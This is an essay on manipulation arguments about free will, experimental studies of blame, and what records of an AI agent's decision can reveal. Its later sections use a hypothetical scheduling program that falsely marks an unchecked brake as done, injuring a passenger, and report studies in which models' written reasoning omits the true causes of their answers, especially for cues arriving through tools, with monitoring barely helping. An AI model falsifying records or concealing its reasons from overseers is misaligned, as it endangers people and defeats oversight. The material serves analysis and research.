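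The argument is that Ernie is not responsible because of how his zygote came about, and that his zygote does not differ in any important way from any other in a deterministic universe. Mele himself is agnostic about compatibilism. Ernie's case is harder to dismiss as science fiction about mind control than Plum's, since the goddess never interferes with him after conception. Ernie closely resembles Mr Puppet, whom scientists design to become a criminal in a story by Greene and Cohen. Engineers who train a program have a role somewhat like the goddess's, but with much less foresight.

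Pereboom's and Mele's arguments have the same form:

1. The manipulated or designed agent is not responsible.
2. No relevant difference separates him from an ordinary agent whose choices earlier events determined.
3. So the ordinary agent is not responsible either.

In McKenna's terms, a compatibilist who rejects premise 2 gives a soft-line reply, and one who rejects premise 1 gives a hard-line reply.

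### Soft-line replies

In Pereboom's original Case 1, the neuroscientists produced every one of Plum's mental states, moment by moment. Critics, including Demetriou in *The Soft-line Solution*, objected that this bypassed Plum, meaning that it did not cause his behaviour through his own beliefs, values and deliberation. Demetriou concluded that Pereboom's argument, rather than compatibilism, was untenable.

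Pereboom's answer is to use a single push of a button in the current version. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, he compares this with ordinary influences on mood. People behave worse after disappointing news and judge others more harshly when something smells bad, but we still regard their reasoning as their own. To show that Plum could still respond to reasons, Pereboom imagines measuring egoism in units. Fifteen units are just enough to guarantee that Plum decides to kill. If Plum had just heard about a pay rise, it would have taken sixteen, so fifteen would not have led him to murder.

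Eddy Nahmias suspected that we excuse Plum because we assume the neuroscientists would have increased the dose if they had needed to. Pereboom therefore adds that their equipment cannot produce more than fifteen units. He still thinks Plum is not responsible, but he accepts that some people may become less confident of this.

Cohen modelled his argument about Betty and the two buttons on Pereboom's cases. He thinks that anyone who rejects one argument must reject the other, because the same kind of control matters to rational deliberation and to responsibility. Caruso, who rejects Cohen's argument but remains a sceptic, replies that deliberation and free will require a person to be the source of an act in different ways.

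Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, argues that direct manipulation changes the kind of causal process that leads to a decision. On this view, Plum does not exercise intentional agency at all in Case 1, because the process runs through another agent's activity in the wrong way, whereas ordinary deterministic causes leave intentional agency intact. This is a strong claim, since Plum still thinks, decides and carries out his decision. A salesman who cheers up a customer with good news in order to sell him a car also influences the customer's decision by changing his mood, and the customer surely buys the car intentionally. A defender of Buckareff's view would have to explain why a radio signal is different.

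A more promising difference lies in Plum's history. In Case 1 he already had a character, and the neuroscientists made him kill White when he would otherwise have refused. In Case 2 their programming helped to make him who he is, so there was no earlier character to override. This difference seems to matter more than how much time has passed. But anyone who relies on it has to say that Plum is responsible in Case 2, even though neuroscientists planned the murder before he could walk. Fischer accepts this. He thinks that Plum does not own his mechanism in Case 1 but could own it in Case 2. Other soft-liners, including Mele and Ishtiyaque Haji, object to the history in Case 2 as well, but Ernie's life after conception is as ordinary as anyone's.

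Some philosophers say that Plum is excused because another agent intended to make him kill. Pereboom replies that Plum would be no more responsible if a machine that nobody designed, or a force field, had produced the same states. That seems right about Case 1, where a freak burst of radiation would excuse Plum as much as someone pressing a button. It is less clearly right about Case 2. If we replace the programmers with a freak event early in Plum's life, he becomes a man with a selfish streak from birth, and people ordinarily blame such a man. So the programmers' intention may matter more in Case 2 than Pereboom allows.

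McKenna, though a compatibilist, advises against relying on soft-line replies. When a compatibilist says a manipulated agent lacks something, the incompatibilist can usually rewrite the story to supply it. To rule out every such revision, the compatibilist would have to show that nobody could artificially reproduce the deterministic causes of a free act, and McKenna sees no convincing way to do that.

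### Hard-line replies

McKenna takes Pereboom's cases in reverse order. He starts with the Plum of Case 4, an ordinary man who can feel remorse, resentment and pride and who developed morally much as other people do. Someone who has not yet taken a side should say that it is *not clear* that this Plum lacks responsibility. If the cases do not differ in any relevant way, the same should go for Case 3, then Case 2 and finally Case 1. Because the incompatibilist is offering the argument, McKenna only has to cast doubt on premise 1, and he does not claim that the Plum of Case 1 *is* responsible.

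Pereboom answers that this treats the undecided person as if she had closed her inquiry. A neutral inquirer is open to further considerations, and Case 1 might show her what to think about Case 4. McKenna agrees that she should be open, and concedes that Cases 1 and 2 ought to move her somewhat towards incompatibilism, but he thinks other examples ought to move her back. One is Ann, whose childhood was marked by a parent's slow death during the early, brutal days of chemotherapy. She came to believe that nobody should squander life, and she regards this history as a source of her freedom. Like Plum in Case 3, Ann did not choose what shaped her, yet most people still think of her as free and responsible. Pereboom admits that this counts against his view, though he says he can still celebrate what she achieved.

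McKenna also thinks that judgements about people like Ann deserve more weight than judgements about remote-controlled professors. People learned to use the concept of responsibility in everyday cases, and they may apply it less reliably in very different ones. This is a fair reason for caution about Case 1, but it helps less with Ernie, whose life is ordinary except for the goddess's plan. McKenna thinks compatibilists can be bolder about Ernie and say that he is responsible.

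If the neuroscientists confessed, many people would feel that their resentment of Plum had been at least partly misplaced, which counts against the hard line. A hard-liner can blame the neuroscientists as well, because blaming them does not reduce the blame that Plum deserves. But Patrick Todd argues that incompatibilism follows even if manipulation merely reduces Plum's blameworthiness. McKenna is willing to grant that it does reduce it but denies that this is decisive. Dwayne Moore has since argued that the leading hard-line replies, McKenna's and a later one by Sofia Jeppsson, both fail.

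Pereboom says that his argument is not "rationally coercive", since he cannot call a compatibilist irrational if her intuitions about the cases differ from his. The four cases are a problem for anyone who excuses Plum in Case 1 but blames him in Case 4 and cannot explain the difference. They are much less of a problem for someone who thinks that overriding a man's character is different from giving him one, and who is prepared to blame people whom others have designed.

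### Finding a manipulator in the record

Plum's brain works the same way in all four cases when he makes his decision, and he would presumably notice no difference between them. Only the earlier part of a complete record could show which case he was in. A soft-liner would excuse Dana if her record revealed that somebody had pressed a button to dull her concern for the passengers just before she picked up the form, but not if it contained only her schooling, her temperament and a bad night's sleep. Pereboom would say, without needing the record, that she did not deserve blame in either case.

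McKenna thinks Pereboom's cases work much as Spinoza's remarks about hidden causes do, by drawing attention to the causes of an act, which makes the agent seem less in control. To counter this, McKenna suggests focusing on Plum's own thoughts and feelings as well. A reader of Dana's record could do the same with hers.

The goddess knows everything Ernie will do, and she made him so that he would do it. Her knowledge alone should not affect his responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that someone can be able to act differently even if there is a detailed set of truths about their future acts. If the goddess had merely found a naturally formed zygote and worked out the rest of its life, Ernie would have been the same man as if she had never looked. Whatever troubles us about his case must come from her design or from determinism.

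### Responding to wrongdoing without desert

If Pereboom is right, nobody deserves blame in the basic sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility*, sceptics then consider responses such as retributive punishment, resentment and indignation unjustified. They do not conclude that the depot must let Dana carry on as before.

Pereboom and Caruso defend protective measures by comparing dangerous offenders with people who carry a serious infectious disease. A carrier does not deserve to lose her liberty, but other people may quarantine her only as far as their safety requires, and they owe her decent treatment. By the same reasoning, the depot could take Dana off inspections until it had good reason to trust her again, but it could not add hardship on the grounds that she deserved it. Caruso also stresses preventing harm by changing the conditions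 that lead to it, which at the depot would mean hiring more staff.

Pereboom also keeps a kind of blame, which is moral protest. The passenger may confront Dana, ask why she signed and object to how little weight she gave his safety. The aim is for her to recognise the wrong, change and make amends, so that people can trust her again. Dana therefore remains answerable. Such protest does not fit well into P. F. Strawson's contrast between resentment and the objective attitude, because the passenger makes no claim about what Dana deserves but still addresses her as someone who can understand a moral reason.

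The word "ought" is harder for a sceptic to keep. In his exchange with the philosopher Dana Nelkin, Pereboom grants that if determinism left an agent no alternative, it would be mistaken and unfair to say that she ought not to have acted as she did, if "ought" expresses a demand on her at that time. Such a demand implies that she could have complied. He keeps a different "ought", which presents an outcome as morally valuable and recommends it for the future. The passenger could therefore tell the inspector that false entries are bad and that she ought not to make another. He could not add, as most people in his position would want to, that she ought to have gone out to the bus that evening.

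Nelkin also asks whether friendship could survive, since friends seem to have obligations to help each other. Pereboom thinks something close to those obligations could serve nearly the same purpose. Friends could still care about each other and reliably help in a crisis without believing they were morally obligated to.

A complete record is more useful for protection and repair than for settling what Dana deserves. The depot could use it to learn how much short staffing and a run of forty clean checks had raised the chance of a false entry, and which of her habits retraining would have to change.

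## What people judge when every cause is known

Sceptics such as Pereboom use arguments to weaken belief in desert. Greene and Cohen (2004), in *For the law, neuroscience changes nothing and everything*, predicted that brain research would weaken it more effectively. They agreed with Morse that neuroscience doesn't threaten the law as written, because courts ask only whether the accused was minimally rational. But they thought most people care about whether it was really *him* who did it, or his upbringing, his genes or his brain. People can contrast him with his brain only if they picture a self separate from it, and Greene and Cohen think there is no such self.

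### Mr Puppet and the transparent bottleneck

In Greene and Cohen's story, Mr Puppet commits murder when a drug deal goes wrong. A scientist testifies that he chose every gene in Mr Puppet's body and scripted every significant event in his life, including how long his mother let him cry before picking him up, to make him what he is. The scientist gets the result he wants with 95 per cent of the people he designs. Mr Puppet is as rational as other murderers, so a court would hold him fully responsible, which Greene and Cohen expect us to find unfair.

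They then ask how he differs from anyone else accused of a crime, since the distant past, the laws of physics and chance together settle what everyone does. They find only one difference, that other people planned his genes and environment, and consider it irrelevant to his freedom. They conclude that "we are all puppets". A compatibilist can resist this step in the same ways as the step from Pereboom's manipulated Plum to the ordinary Plum.

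Greene and Cohen also thought that ordinary people would take this step once they could see the causes. Everything that influences a person's behaviour, from her genes to her grandmother's advice, must act through her brain. As long as the mind is a "black box", people can imagine a free self at work inside it. Neuroscience could make it a "transparent bottleneck", a narrow passage in which all the causes are visible. Greene and Cohen imagine a woman watching a film of her own brain as she chooses between soup and salad. Software colours the neurons that favour each dish, and she can stop the film when one group wins. They predicted that jurors who had grown up with such scanners would see no point in asking whether a man who killed his wife in a rage truly deserved punishment. Courts would still punish offenders, but for practical reasons.

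A film of Dana's brain would show her reasoning, just as her record does, so viewers could still conclude that her reasoning made a difference. Greene and Cohen acknowledged that their prediction might be false.

### Predicting how Jill will vote

In *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, Nahmias and Thompson tested a story much like the film. A woman named Jill (not the Jill who steals a necklace) wears a brain scanner for a month. Neuroscientists use her brain activity to predict everything she will decide before she is aware of deciding it. Their predictions are always right, even when she tries to trick them by changing her mind at the last second. They cannot alter her brain. On election day they predict that she will vote for Green for governor, and she does.

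Of the 147 students who completed the survey, 122 passed the comprehension and attention checks, and the researchers analysed only their answers. Of these students, 90.2 per cent agreed that Jill was responsible for her vote. Only 11.5 per cent agreed that people would not truly deserve blame for their bad actions if the technology existed. Eighty per cent said such a scanner could exist one day, and none of those who doubted it gave the existence of a soul as the reason.

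In another version, the neuroscientists could change Jill's decisions without her noticing. When they altered her vote, 74.3 per cent of 166 participants said she was not responsible for it. When they left her vote alone, 83.2 per cent held her responsible. *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'* (Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter, 2014) reports the same contrast between prediction and manipulation in three experiments. The results differed little whether the story stressed that the mind is physical or replaced the brain scanner with mind readers.

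Nahmias and Thompson explain these results with an idea they call causal competition. People hesitate to hold someone responsible if they think that something other than her own reasons fully caused her behaviour. Most readers assumed that the neuroscientists were observing Jill's reasons at work in her brain, so the brain activity did not compete with her reasons. The minority who said she was not free or responsible also tended to believe in bypassing, the view that her reasons had no effect on what she did. The correlation between the two answers was 0.59, but this does not show which belief came first. A reader who had already decided that Jill was not free might then have concluded that her reasons did nothing.

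People's judgments also depend on how scientists describe their findings. In *Is Free Will an Illusion?*, Nahmias reports a pilot study in which 152 people read about an imaginary experiment that predicted students' choices of courses with 70 per cent accuracy. One group read a version in which the headline called free will an illusion and the scientist compared conscious experience to watching a play, and 63 per cent of them thought the experiment was evidence against free will. The other group read the same findings under a headline about how free will works, and only 16 per cent thought so. People seem to rely heavily on someone to tell them what a demonstration means, although Greene and Cohen expected detailed demonstrations to persuade people without complicated arguments.

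### Whether readers accept the story

The high figures for Jill may not show that most people are compatibilists, or even that they can combine responsibility with perfect prediction. In *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2015) suspected that readers had changed the story in their own minds. They gave the same texts to American adults online and analysed 102 responses. Of those who read the version with prediction alone, 94 per cent said that Jill chose freely, while everyone who read the version with manipulation said that she did not. The researchers then compared the two groups' answers to three further questions.

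| Question about Jill | "Yes" among those who called the predicted vote free | "Yes" among those who called the manipulated vote unfree |
|---|---|---|
| After the brain activity occurred, could she have voted for someone else? | 69% | 12% |
| When she became aware of how she was going to vote, could she have voted for someone else? | 81% | 26% |
| At that point, could she have changed her mind and voted for someone else? | 84% | 21% |

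Sixty per cent of those who called the predicted vote free answered yes to all three. Rose and colleagues think this contradicts the story, in which the brain activity predicts the vote with certainty. In their view, readers already believe that free choices are undetermined, and this belief distorts how they understand the story. If so, the 94 per cent were judging a choice they took to be still open, and their answers are not evidence that they would call a determined choice free. A second experiment, with 89 people and a seven-point scale, gave weaker support for this interpretation. Average agreement that Jill could have voted differently was between 4.4 and 4.9, where 4 is neutral.

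This is a serious objection to using the figures as support for compatibilism, but it does not show that readers are incompatibilists. Like "could have done otherwise", "could have voted for someone else" is ambiguous. A reader might mean only that Jill would have voted for someone else if she had preferred to. That is true when her vote is merely predicted, but false when the neuroscientists manipulate her, because she would have voted however they made her vote. A reader who meant this would give the pattern of answers in the table. About three in ten of those who called the predicted vote free also said that Jill could not have voted differently once the brain activity had occurred. They seem to think, as compatibilists do, that a choice can be free even if its outcome is fixed.

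In their last experiment, Rose and colleagues adapted the story and had readers imagine rolling time back and letting events unfold again. This leaves less room for the compatibilist reading, because everything before the choice stays the same. They again found that readers read a belief in undetermined choice into the story, though here it went beyond the story without contradicting it.

Both interpretations raise problems for Greene and Cohen's prediction. If Nahmias and Thompson are right, most people's idea of responsibility contains little that neuroscience could refute. If Rose and colleagues are right, people do believe in undetermined choice but may keep that belief even after reading a story in which scientists can predict everything. Still, reading a story for a few minutes is a weak test of the prediction, which was about people who had grown up with a brain scanner in every classroom.

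### When the act is harmful

Jill's vote harms nobody, so readers have no reason to resent her. The same voting story appeared in the first experiment by Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter. Stories about determinism have included real wrongs, such as the theft of the necklace. Nahmias and Thompson also discuss a story by Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe in which a man in a deterministic universe murders his family. People tend to hold such a man responsible, although most deny responsibility when asked about that universe in general terms. Nichols and Knobe at first thought that anger at the murder distorted people's judgement, but Knobe later gave up this explanation.

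Monterosso, Royzman and Schwartz (2005), in *Explaining Away Responsibility*, asked students and suburban residents about undesirable behaviour that had an identified cause. The cause was either physiological, such as a chemical imbalance, or an experience, such as having abusive parents. They also varied how uniformly people with that cause behaved that way, and whether deterrence affected the behaviour. Physiological causes excused people more than experiences did, and participants more often called the resulting behaviour "automatic". Uniformity had a smaller effect, which is surprising if people excuse behaviour because its causes made it inevitable, since uniformity is the best sign of inevitability. An abusive parent is as much a cause as a chemical imbalance, and Dana's record would contain causes of both kinds. Readers might therefore judge her more leniently if an investigator explained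 her bad night by her brain chemistry than if he wrote that she was tired.

Judges are more used to such explanations. In *The double-edged sword*, Aspinwall, Brown and Tabery (2012) gave 181 American state trial judges a case in which a man diagnosed with psychopathy had committed a violent assault. Some also read expert testimony linking his psychopathy to a gene. The genetic explanation reduced the average sentence from 13.9 years to 12.8, or by about 8 per cent, according to *Neuroscientific and Genetic Evidence in Criminal Cases* (Guillen Gonzalez, Bittlinger and colleagues, 2019). Critics objected that the researchers had told the judges treatment would not help and had included no group that judged the man without the diagnosis.

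Other researchers repeated the experiment with German judges and found that the genetic evidence lowered their ratings of the man's legal responsibility but did not change the average sentence. When the prosecution presented this evidence, the share of judges who ordered him into a psychiatric hospital rose from 6 to 23 per cent. Guillen Gonzalez and colleagues then gave 317 German law students a manslaughter case in which the expert attributed the defendant's psychopathy to a brain injury, attributed it to a gene, or offered no biological explanation. Students rated him more legally responsible when the expert gave no biological explanation, but the explanations did not significantly affect the prison sentence or the type of custody.

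Mock jurors have been just as inconsistent. The review *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom* includes an experiment with 825 participants in which brain scans supporting a diagnosis did not change how often people chose a death sentence. In another experiment, with 237 participants, a neuroscientist testified that frontal lobe damage had left the defendant unable to premeditate, but this changed neither the verdict nor the sentence. But in *To Use or Not to Use*, 250 American adults gave longer sentences for an impulsive killing when they read that the killer had a genetic risk than when they read only that he was impulsive.

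Part of the difficulty is that a criminal sentence depends on more than blame. If a gene makes someone seem less guilty but more dangerous, a judge has one reason to shorten his time in custody and another to lengthen it. Allen, Vold and colleagues (2019), in *Reconciling the opposing effects of neurobiological evidence on criminal sentencing judgments*, separated prison from compulsory hospital treatment and found that evidence about the brain led people to recommend less prison and more compulsory treatment. That resembles what Greene and Cohen predicted, but it may show only that people thought this defendant was ill. Pernu and Elzein (2020), in *From Neuroscience to Law*, find that neuroscience has had relatively little influence in actual courts.

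Another group of experiments tried to weaken people's belief in free will in general. In some of them, participants attributed less responsibility and favoured weaker punishments, but later work has called some of the findings into question (Monroe, Brady and Malle, 2016). A commentary from New Hampshire Public Radio (2014) raised another problem with one experiment, in which people read about neuroscience. If determinism changed their judgements, reading about brain processes that are *not* deterministic should have a different effect. Without that comparison, researchers can't tell whether people respond to inevitability or just to mechanical descriptions of people.

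None of these experiments on harmful acts gave people a record close to complete. A gene or a brain injury is one cause among thousands, and it suggests that something is wrong with the defendant, whereas most of the causes in Dana's record would be ordinary. The story about Jill's scanner comes closer to a complete record, but Jill does nothing wrong in it.

Dana, the wrongdoer, also reads the record. In *Self-serving beliefs about science* (Cruz and Mata, 2024), 124 Portuguese students described a good deed and a bad one, either their own or an acquaintance's, and rated how well science could explain each on a nine-point scale. They rated their own bad deeds as more explainable than their good ones, at 7.08 against 6.31. Their ratings of acquaintances' bad and good deeds, 6.53 and 6.35, were too close to count as a difference. Cruz and Mata argue that people welcome a scientific explanation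 of their own wrongdoing because it lets them place the cause outside their control. Dana should therefore be wary if her own record seems to her a more convincing excuse than a colleague's would.

### Applying the findings to a machine

These studies did not ask people to blame a machine or its makers, so they support only guesses about the maintenance program. Nahmias and Thompson mention that when people read about a deterministic universe, fewer of them think determinism bypasses the workings of a computer program than think it bypasses human decisions. People apparently have no trouble accepting that a fully determined program does what it does because of its own internal states, but that doesn't mean they would be willing to blame it.

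If causal competition works for programs as it does for people, the way an engineer describes the log should affect whom people blame. She could write that the program had the goal of releasing vehicles on time and treated an unchecked brake as acceptable, or she could describe the same event as a series of numerical operations. Readers of the first description should be more inclined to blame the program, and readers of the second to look for a person responsible. The results on manipulation suggest that readers would blame the engineers most readily if the engineers had intended the false entry, as Mr Puppet's designer intended the murder. Researchers could test this by giving people the same harm and the same log and varying only the description and what the engineers intended.

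### From people's judgements to desert

Even if nine in ten people agreed on whether to blame Dana after reading her entire record, they could be wrong. If they blamed her, their mistake might be assuming that she could have gone out to the bus with exactly the same past. Some of those who excused her might have concluded that her reasons played no part in what she did. Her reasons did play a part, however many causes they had.

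People's judgements still matter to arguments that rely on claims about what people think, such as Greene and Cohen's claim that the ordinary idea of free will is libertarian and that retribution depends on it. If most people's idea of desert never required undetermined choices, discovering that there are none would not rule out desert as they understand it. A sceptic could answer that people have been blaming one another on inadequate grounds, but would then need an argument about what desert requires, such as Pereboom's, rather than just an appeal to common sense.

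Experiments can also reveal judgements that people would find hard to defend. Someone who excuses a man because of a chemical imbalance but not because of an equally damaging childhood should be able to say why. He might believe that the imbalance impaired the man's ability to respond to reasons and the childhood did not, which an investigator could check. If he can't give an explanation of this kind, he has less reason to trust either judgement. The contrast between prediction and manipulation is easier to defend, because a manipulator, unlike a mere predictor, can change a person's vote whatever her reasons are.

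Greene and Cohen think the law is legitimate only if it adequately reflects society's moral intuitions. If they are right, and future jurors do lose interest in retribution, legislators would have a reason to change how courts punish. But the jurors' change of heart would not show that earlier punishments were undeserved.

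## What the record of a machine's decision shows

Nobody could compile Dana's record, because most of the events in it took place in her brain or in the distant past and left no trace. The scheduling program at the other depot ran on computers that can save every number they calculate, so a complete record of its false entry looks much easier to get. How complete the records of present machine agents are depends on what their engineers save.

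*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a design used by many current agents. A language model reads a text and continues it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Ordinary software assembles the text, turns the model's output into actions, such as an entry in a maintenance database, and adds the results to the text for the next round. Suppose the scheduling program has this design.

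### Logs, computations, explanations and self-reports

The simplest record is a log. Hydari and Iqbal recommend logging the text the model received, its output, the action that followed, what the tools returned and any retries or blocked actions, because the final result often doesn't show where two runs began to differ. The depot's log might contain the staff rota, forty clean brake checks and the command that marked the new check as done. It would not show how the model got from the rota and the checks to the command. *Chronicle* (2026) describes a tool for recording agents and notes that each log entry holds a step's input and output but not the work done in between.

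To capture that work, the engineers need a record of the computation, including the model's weights, its activations and the random seed. The weights are the numbers that training adjusted, and they stay the same between requests. The activations are the intermediate numbers the model calculates from a particular text. The seed determines the random-looking draws that the software uses to choose tokens. Engineers who run a model on their own computers can save all of this, but if the depot rents the model from another company, it will probably have only the log.

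An explanation describes the computation in terms a person can follow, such as that a long run of clean checks led the model to treat the brakes as safe. It omits nearly all the numbers and may omit some of the causes. A self-report is the program's own account of its reasons, written before it acts or when someone asks afterwards. It is the easiest record to read, but it may not be true.

All of these depend on the program's training history. Training produced the weights, so it is the program's counterpart to Dana's schooling, and a complete record has to include it. Outsiders can usually recover only part of it. Richard Young (not the Young who proposed the twin-world condition) tested twelve models in *Lie to Me* (2026) and describes only two, both called OLMo, as fully open, meaning that anyone can obtain their training data and code as well as their weights. Even training OLMo again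 on the same data might not reproduce its weights. According to research reviewed in *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), small differences in how computers carry out the arithmetic of training can change the result about as much as a new random seed does. A list of every text in the training data also would not by itself show which texts made a program willing to write a false entry.

### Why the same input can give different outputs

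The engineers could try to check their record by running the decision again, but the program will often make a different entry even when given exactly the same text.

One cause is sampling. The model gives a score z to each token it could write next, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is a setting called the temperature. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-support agent with four possible next steps, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At T = 1, the agent has a 63.7 per cent chance of looking up the order, 20.2 per cent of passing the case to someone else, 14.2 per cent of asking a question and 1.9 per cent of refusing the request. The software then draws a number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.637 selects the lookup, one from 0.637 to 0.839 passes the case on, and so on. Lowering T to 0.5 raises the chance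 of a lookup to 86.9 per cent. Each action changes what the agent reads next, so one different draw can lead to a very different outcome.

The draws only look random. The software calculates them from the seed, so the same seed gives the same draws.

At a temperature of zero, the software picks the highest-scoring token and makes no random draws. The output can still vary because computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can matter. For example, a computer that keeps only four digits would round 1,000 plus 0.4 back to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 would give 1,000 again. If it added the two 0.4s first, it would get 0.8, and adding that to 1,000 would give 1,001. A busy service processes several people's requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a difference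 in the last digit can change which token comes first when two have almost equal scores.

This variation does not support libertarianism about free will, because every difference has an ordinary cause. But a complete record of the false entry might have to include the requests that strangers sent to the same computer at the same moment. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that removes this dependence on other requests by keeping the arithmetic the same however many are processed together in a batch.

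### What exact replay requires

*Repair or Resample?* (2026) sets out four conditions for replaying an agent's run:

1. The task, the starting state, the code and the settings are the same.
2. The software around the model always does the same thing when it is in the same state and receives the same results.
3. The recording includes every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the agent's state.
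4. Before using a recorded result, the software checks that it belongs at that point in the run.

A replay can work even if the model is not deterministic, because the software supplies the model's recorded responses instead of running it again. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that works this way. Such a replay can confirm that the log accounts for everything the surrounding software did, but the model makes no decision during the replay.

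To reproduce the program's decision, the engineers have to run the model from the same starting state, with the same weights, seed and order of arithmetic. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that a model on a local computer produced identical runs when it had a fixed seed and handled one request at a time. Hosted models repeat their runs less reliably, so the paper's method reports how often the replayed action matches the original. The provider may also have changed the model between runs, so *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes another recording tool, treats running the same prompt a month later as a new experiment.

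Altering one factor may also lead the program to request information it did not request originally, such as the date of the bus's last service, and the recording will not contain it. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recommends having a rule for such requests. It also recommends resetting anything the program can change, since otherwise the second replay might begin with the brake check already marked as done.

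### Whether written reasoning gives the real reasons

Many models write out a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If these steps were reliable, the engineers would only need to read what the program wrote before it made the false entry.

Researchers plant hints to test whether a model acknowledges what caused its answer. Young gave twelve models 498 multiple-choice questions and added hints, such as a user's suggestion that a certain answer was right. When a hint changed a model's answer, it was one of the causes of that answer, so he counted how often the model acknowledged it. Over 41,832 runs, the rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for one model to 89.9 per cent for another. Earlier research that he cites found rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. These figures depend partly on what researchers count as an acknowledgement.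 Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates that differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points.

An agent like the depot's program gets much of its information from databases and messages rather than directly from a user. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether the source affects what a model's reasoning records. They gave 15 models contested questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with evidence of which side the user favoured. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and came either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call. The researchers kept only cases in which the model had taken no firm side without the evidence. They then counted how many of the answers that followed the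 user's preference came with reasoning that recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the evidence came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, by between 8 and 77 percentage points. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. For example, if half of all answers follow the user's preference and the reasoning records the decision in 40 per cent of those, then 30 per cent of all answers (0.5 × 0.6) follow the preference with no record of the decision. For every model, the share of such unrecorded answers was higher when the evidence came from a tool than when it came from the user. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed that difference by at most 7 percentage points. Gema and colleagues measured only what the models reported in their reasoning and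 did not test whether that reasoning produced the answer.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task well. The depot's program might need written steps to plan a week of maintenance, but it could make a false entry without them. Its written reasoning may therefore be least reliable about the false entry that led to the passenger's injury.

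### Whether a model can report its own states

The engineers could also ask the program what was going on inside it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether such answers can be accurate, using models made by Anthropic, where he works. For each of 50 words, he asked a model about the word, recorded its activations and subtracted the average for other words, which left a pattern that represented the word. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, added the pattern to its activations and asked whether it detected an injected thought. He counted a trial as a success only if the model said yes before mentioning the word and then named the right concept.

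Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the most effective setting. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean" and the model denied detecting anything, but added that the ocean remained calm. He warns that even in successful trials the model may have made up the other details, and that failures of introspection "remain the norm". He ran the tests before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer models may give different results.

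Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, suggest that the models detected only that something was unusual. The researchers could not test the Claude model Lindsey had used, so they used models with public weights. In some trials they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, without changing its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B detected real injections much as Claude had, but they also reported injections in these trials. When they were also allowed to answer that someone had manipulated the text, Llama did little better than guessing and Qwen mostly reported no intervention. The researchers conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, not that models lack it.

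Training can improve the results. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) mentions an experiment in which trained models detected up to 95.5 per cent of injections and named 71.2 per cent of the concepts, none of which they had been trained on. Singh and colleagues caution that training may only give a model a mechanism for this task. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), finds mixed evidence on whether models have special access to their own states.

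Even a model that passed every trial would only have recognised a concept that somebody had planted. The causes of an ordinary choice are harder to name, because many activations contribute to it and none need stand out. Singh and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people often make up explanations of their own behaviour, so before Dana had her record, she too might have been wrong about why she signed.

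### Explaining the computation

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its weights and activations, and they can sometimes show that a self-report is false. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes a study in which Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes wrote plausible steps to support an answer it had been given, although a different computation had produced its response and nobody could have told this from the text alone.

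The researchers found it with an attribution graph, a diagram of how strongly the parts of a model influenced one another as it processed one text. *WASD* (2026) explains that Anthropic's tool for drawing these graphs first builds a more readable replacement that approximates the original model, so the explanation is only as good as the approximation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) instead divides a model's own weights into components and draws graphs of those. The paper calls its explanations incomplete because nobody can calculate the model's output from such a graph without going back to the model. It adds that its way of measuring influence can underestimate how much difference removing a component would make.

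Suppose the depot's engineers found a component that was active when the model read about the forty clean checks, and switching it off made false entries rarer. They would have found a real cause. But according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it is hard to tell whether such a component produces the behaviour by itself or together with other mechanisms.

### Replaying the false entry

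The engineers can learn something about the program's reasons without understanding its computation. The figures below are invented.

First, they replay the decision 1,000 times on a local computer with the original seed, and the program makes the false entry every time. Next, they change only the seed, using a new one for each replay, and the program makes the false entry 700 times. Then, still using new seeds, they add one sentence to the maintenance notes that the program reads.

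| Sentence added to the notes | False entries in 1,000 replays |
|---|---|
| None | 700 |
| The bus is due to be repainted next month | 690 |
| If nobody checks the brakes, a passenger could be injured | 120 |
| Brake failure on this bus could hurt someone | 150 |
| An auditor will review tonight's entries | 60 |

The stated risk of injury cuts the rate from 70 per cent to 12 per cent. Chance could not plausibly explain this 58-point drop, since with 1,000 replays in each group its margin of error is about 3.5 points. The repainting result shows that adding a sentence does not always have this effect, and the second warning makes it unlikely that the program was reacting to the word "injured".

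The replays measure responsiveness to reasons more directly than anything in Dana's record could, because the engineers change the reason and see what the program does. They do not separate recognising a reason (receptivity) from acting on it (reactivity). In the 120 replays where the program made a false entry despite the warning, it may have failed to recognise the risk, or recognised it and gone ahead. The program's written reasoning might help the engineers tell which happened, as far as they could trust it.

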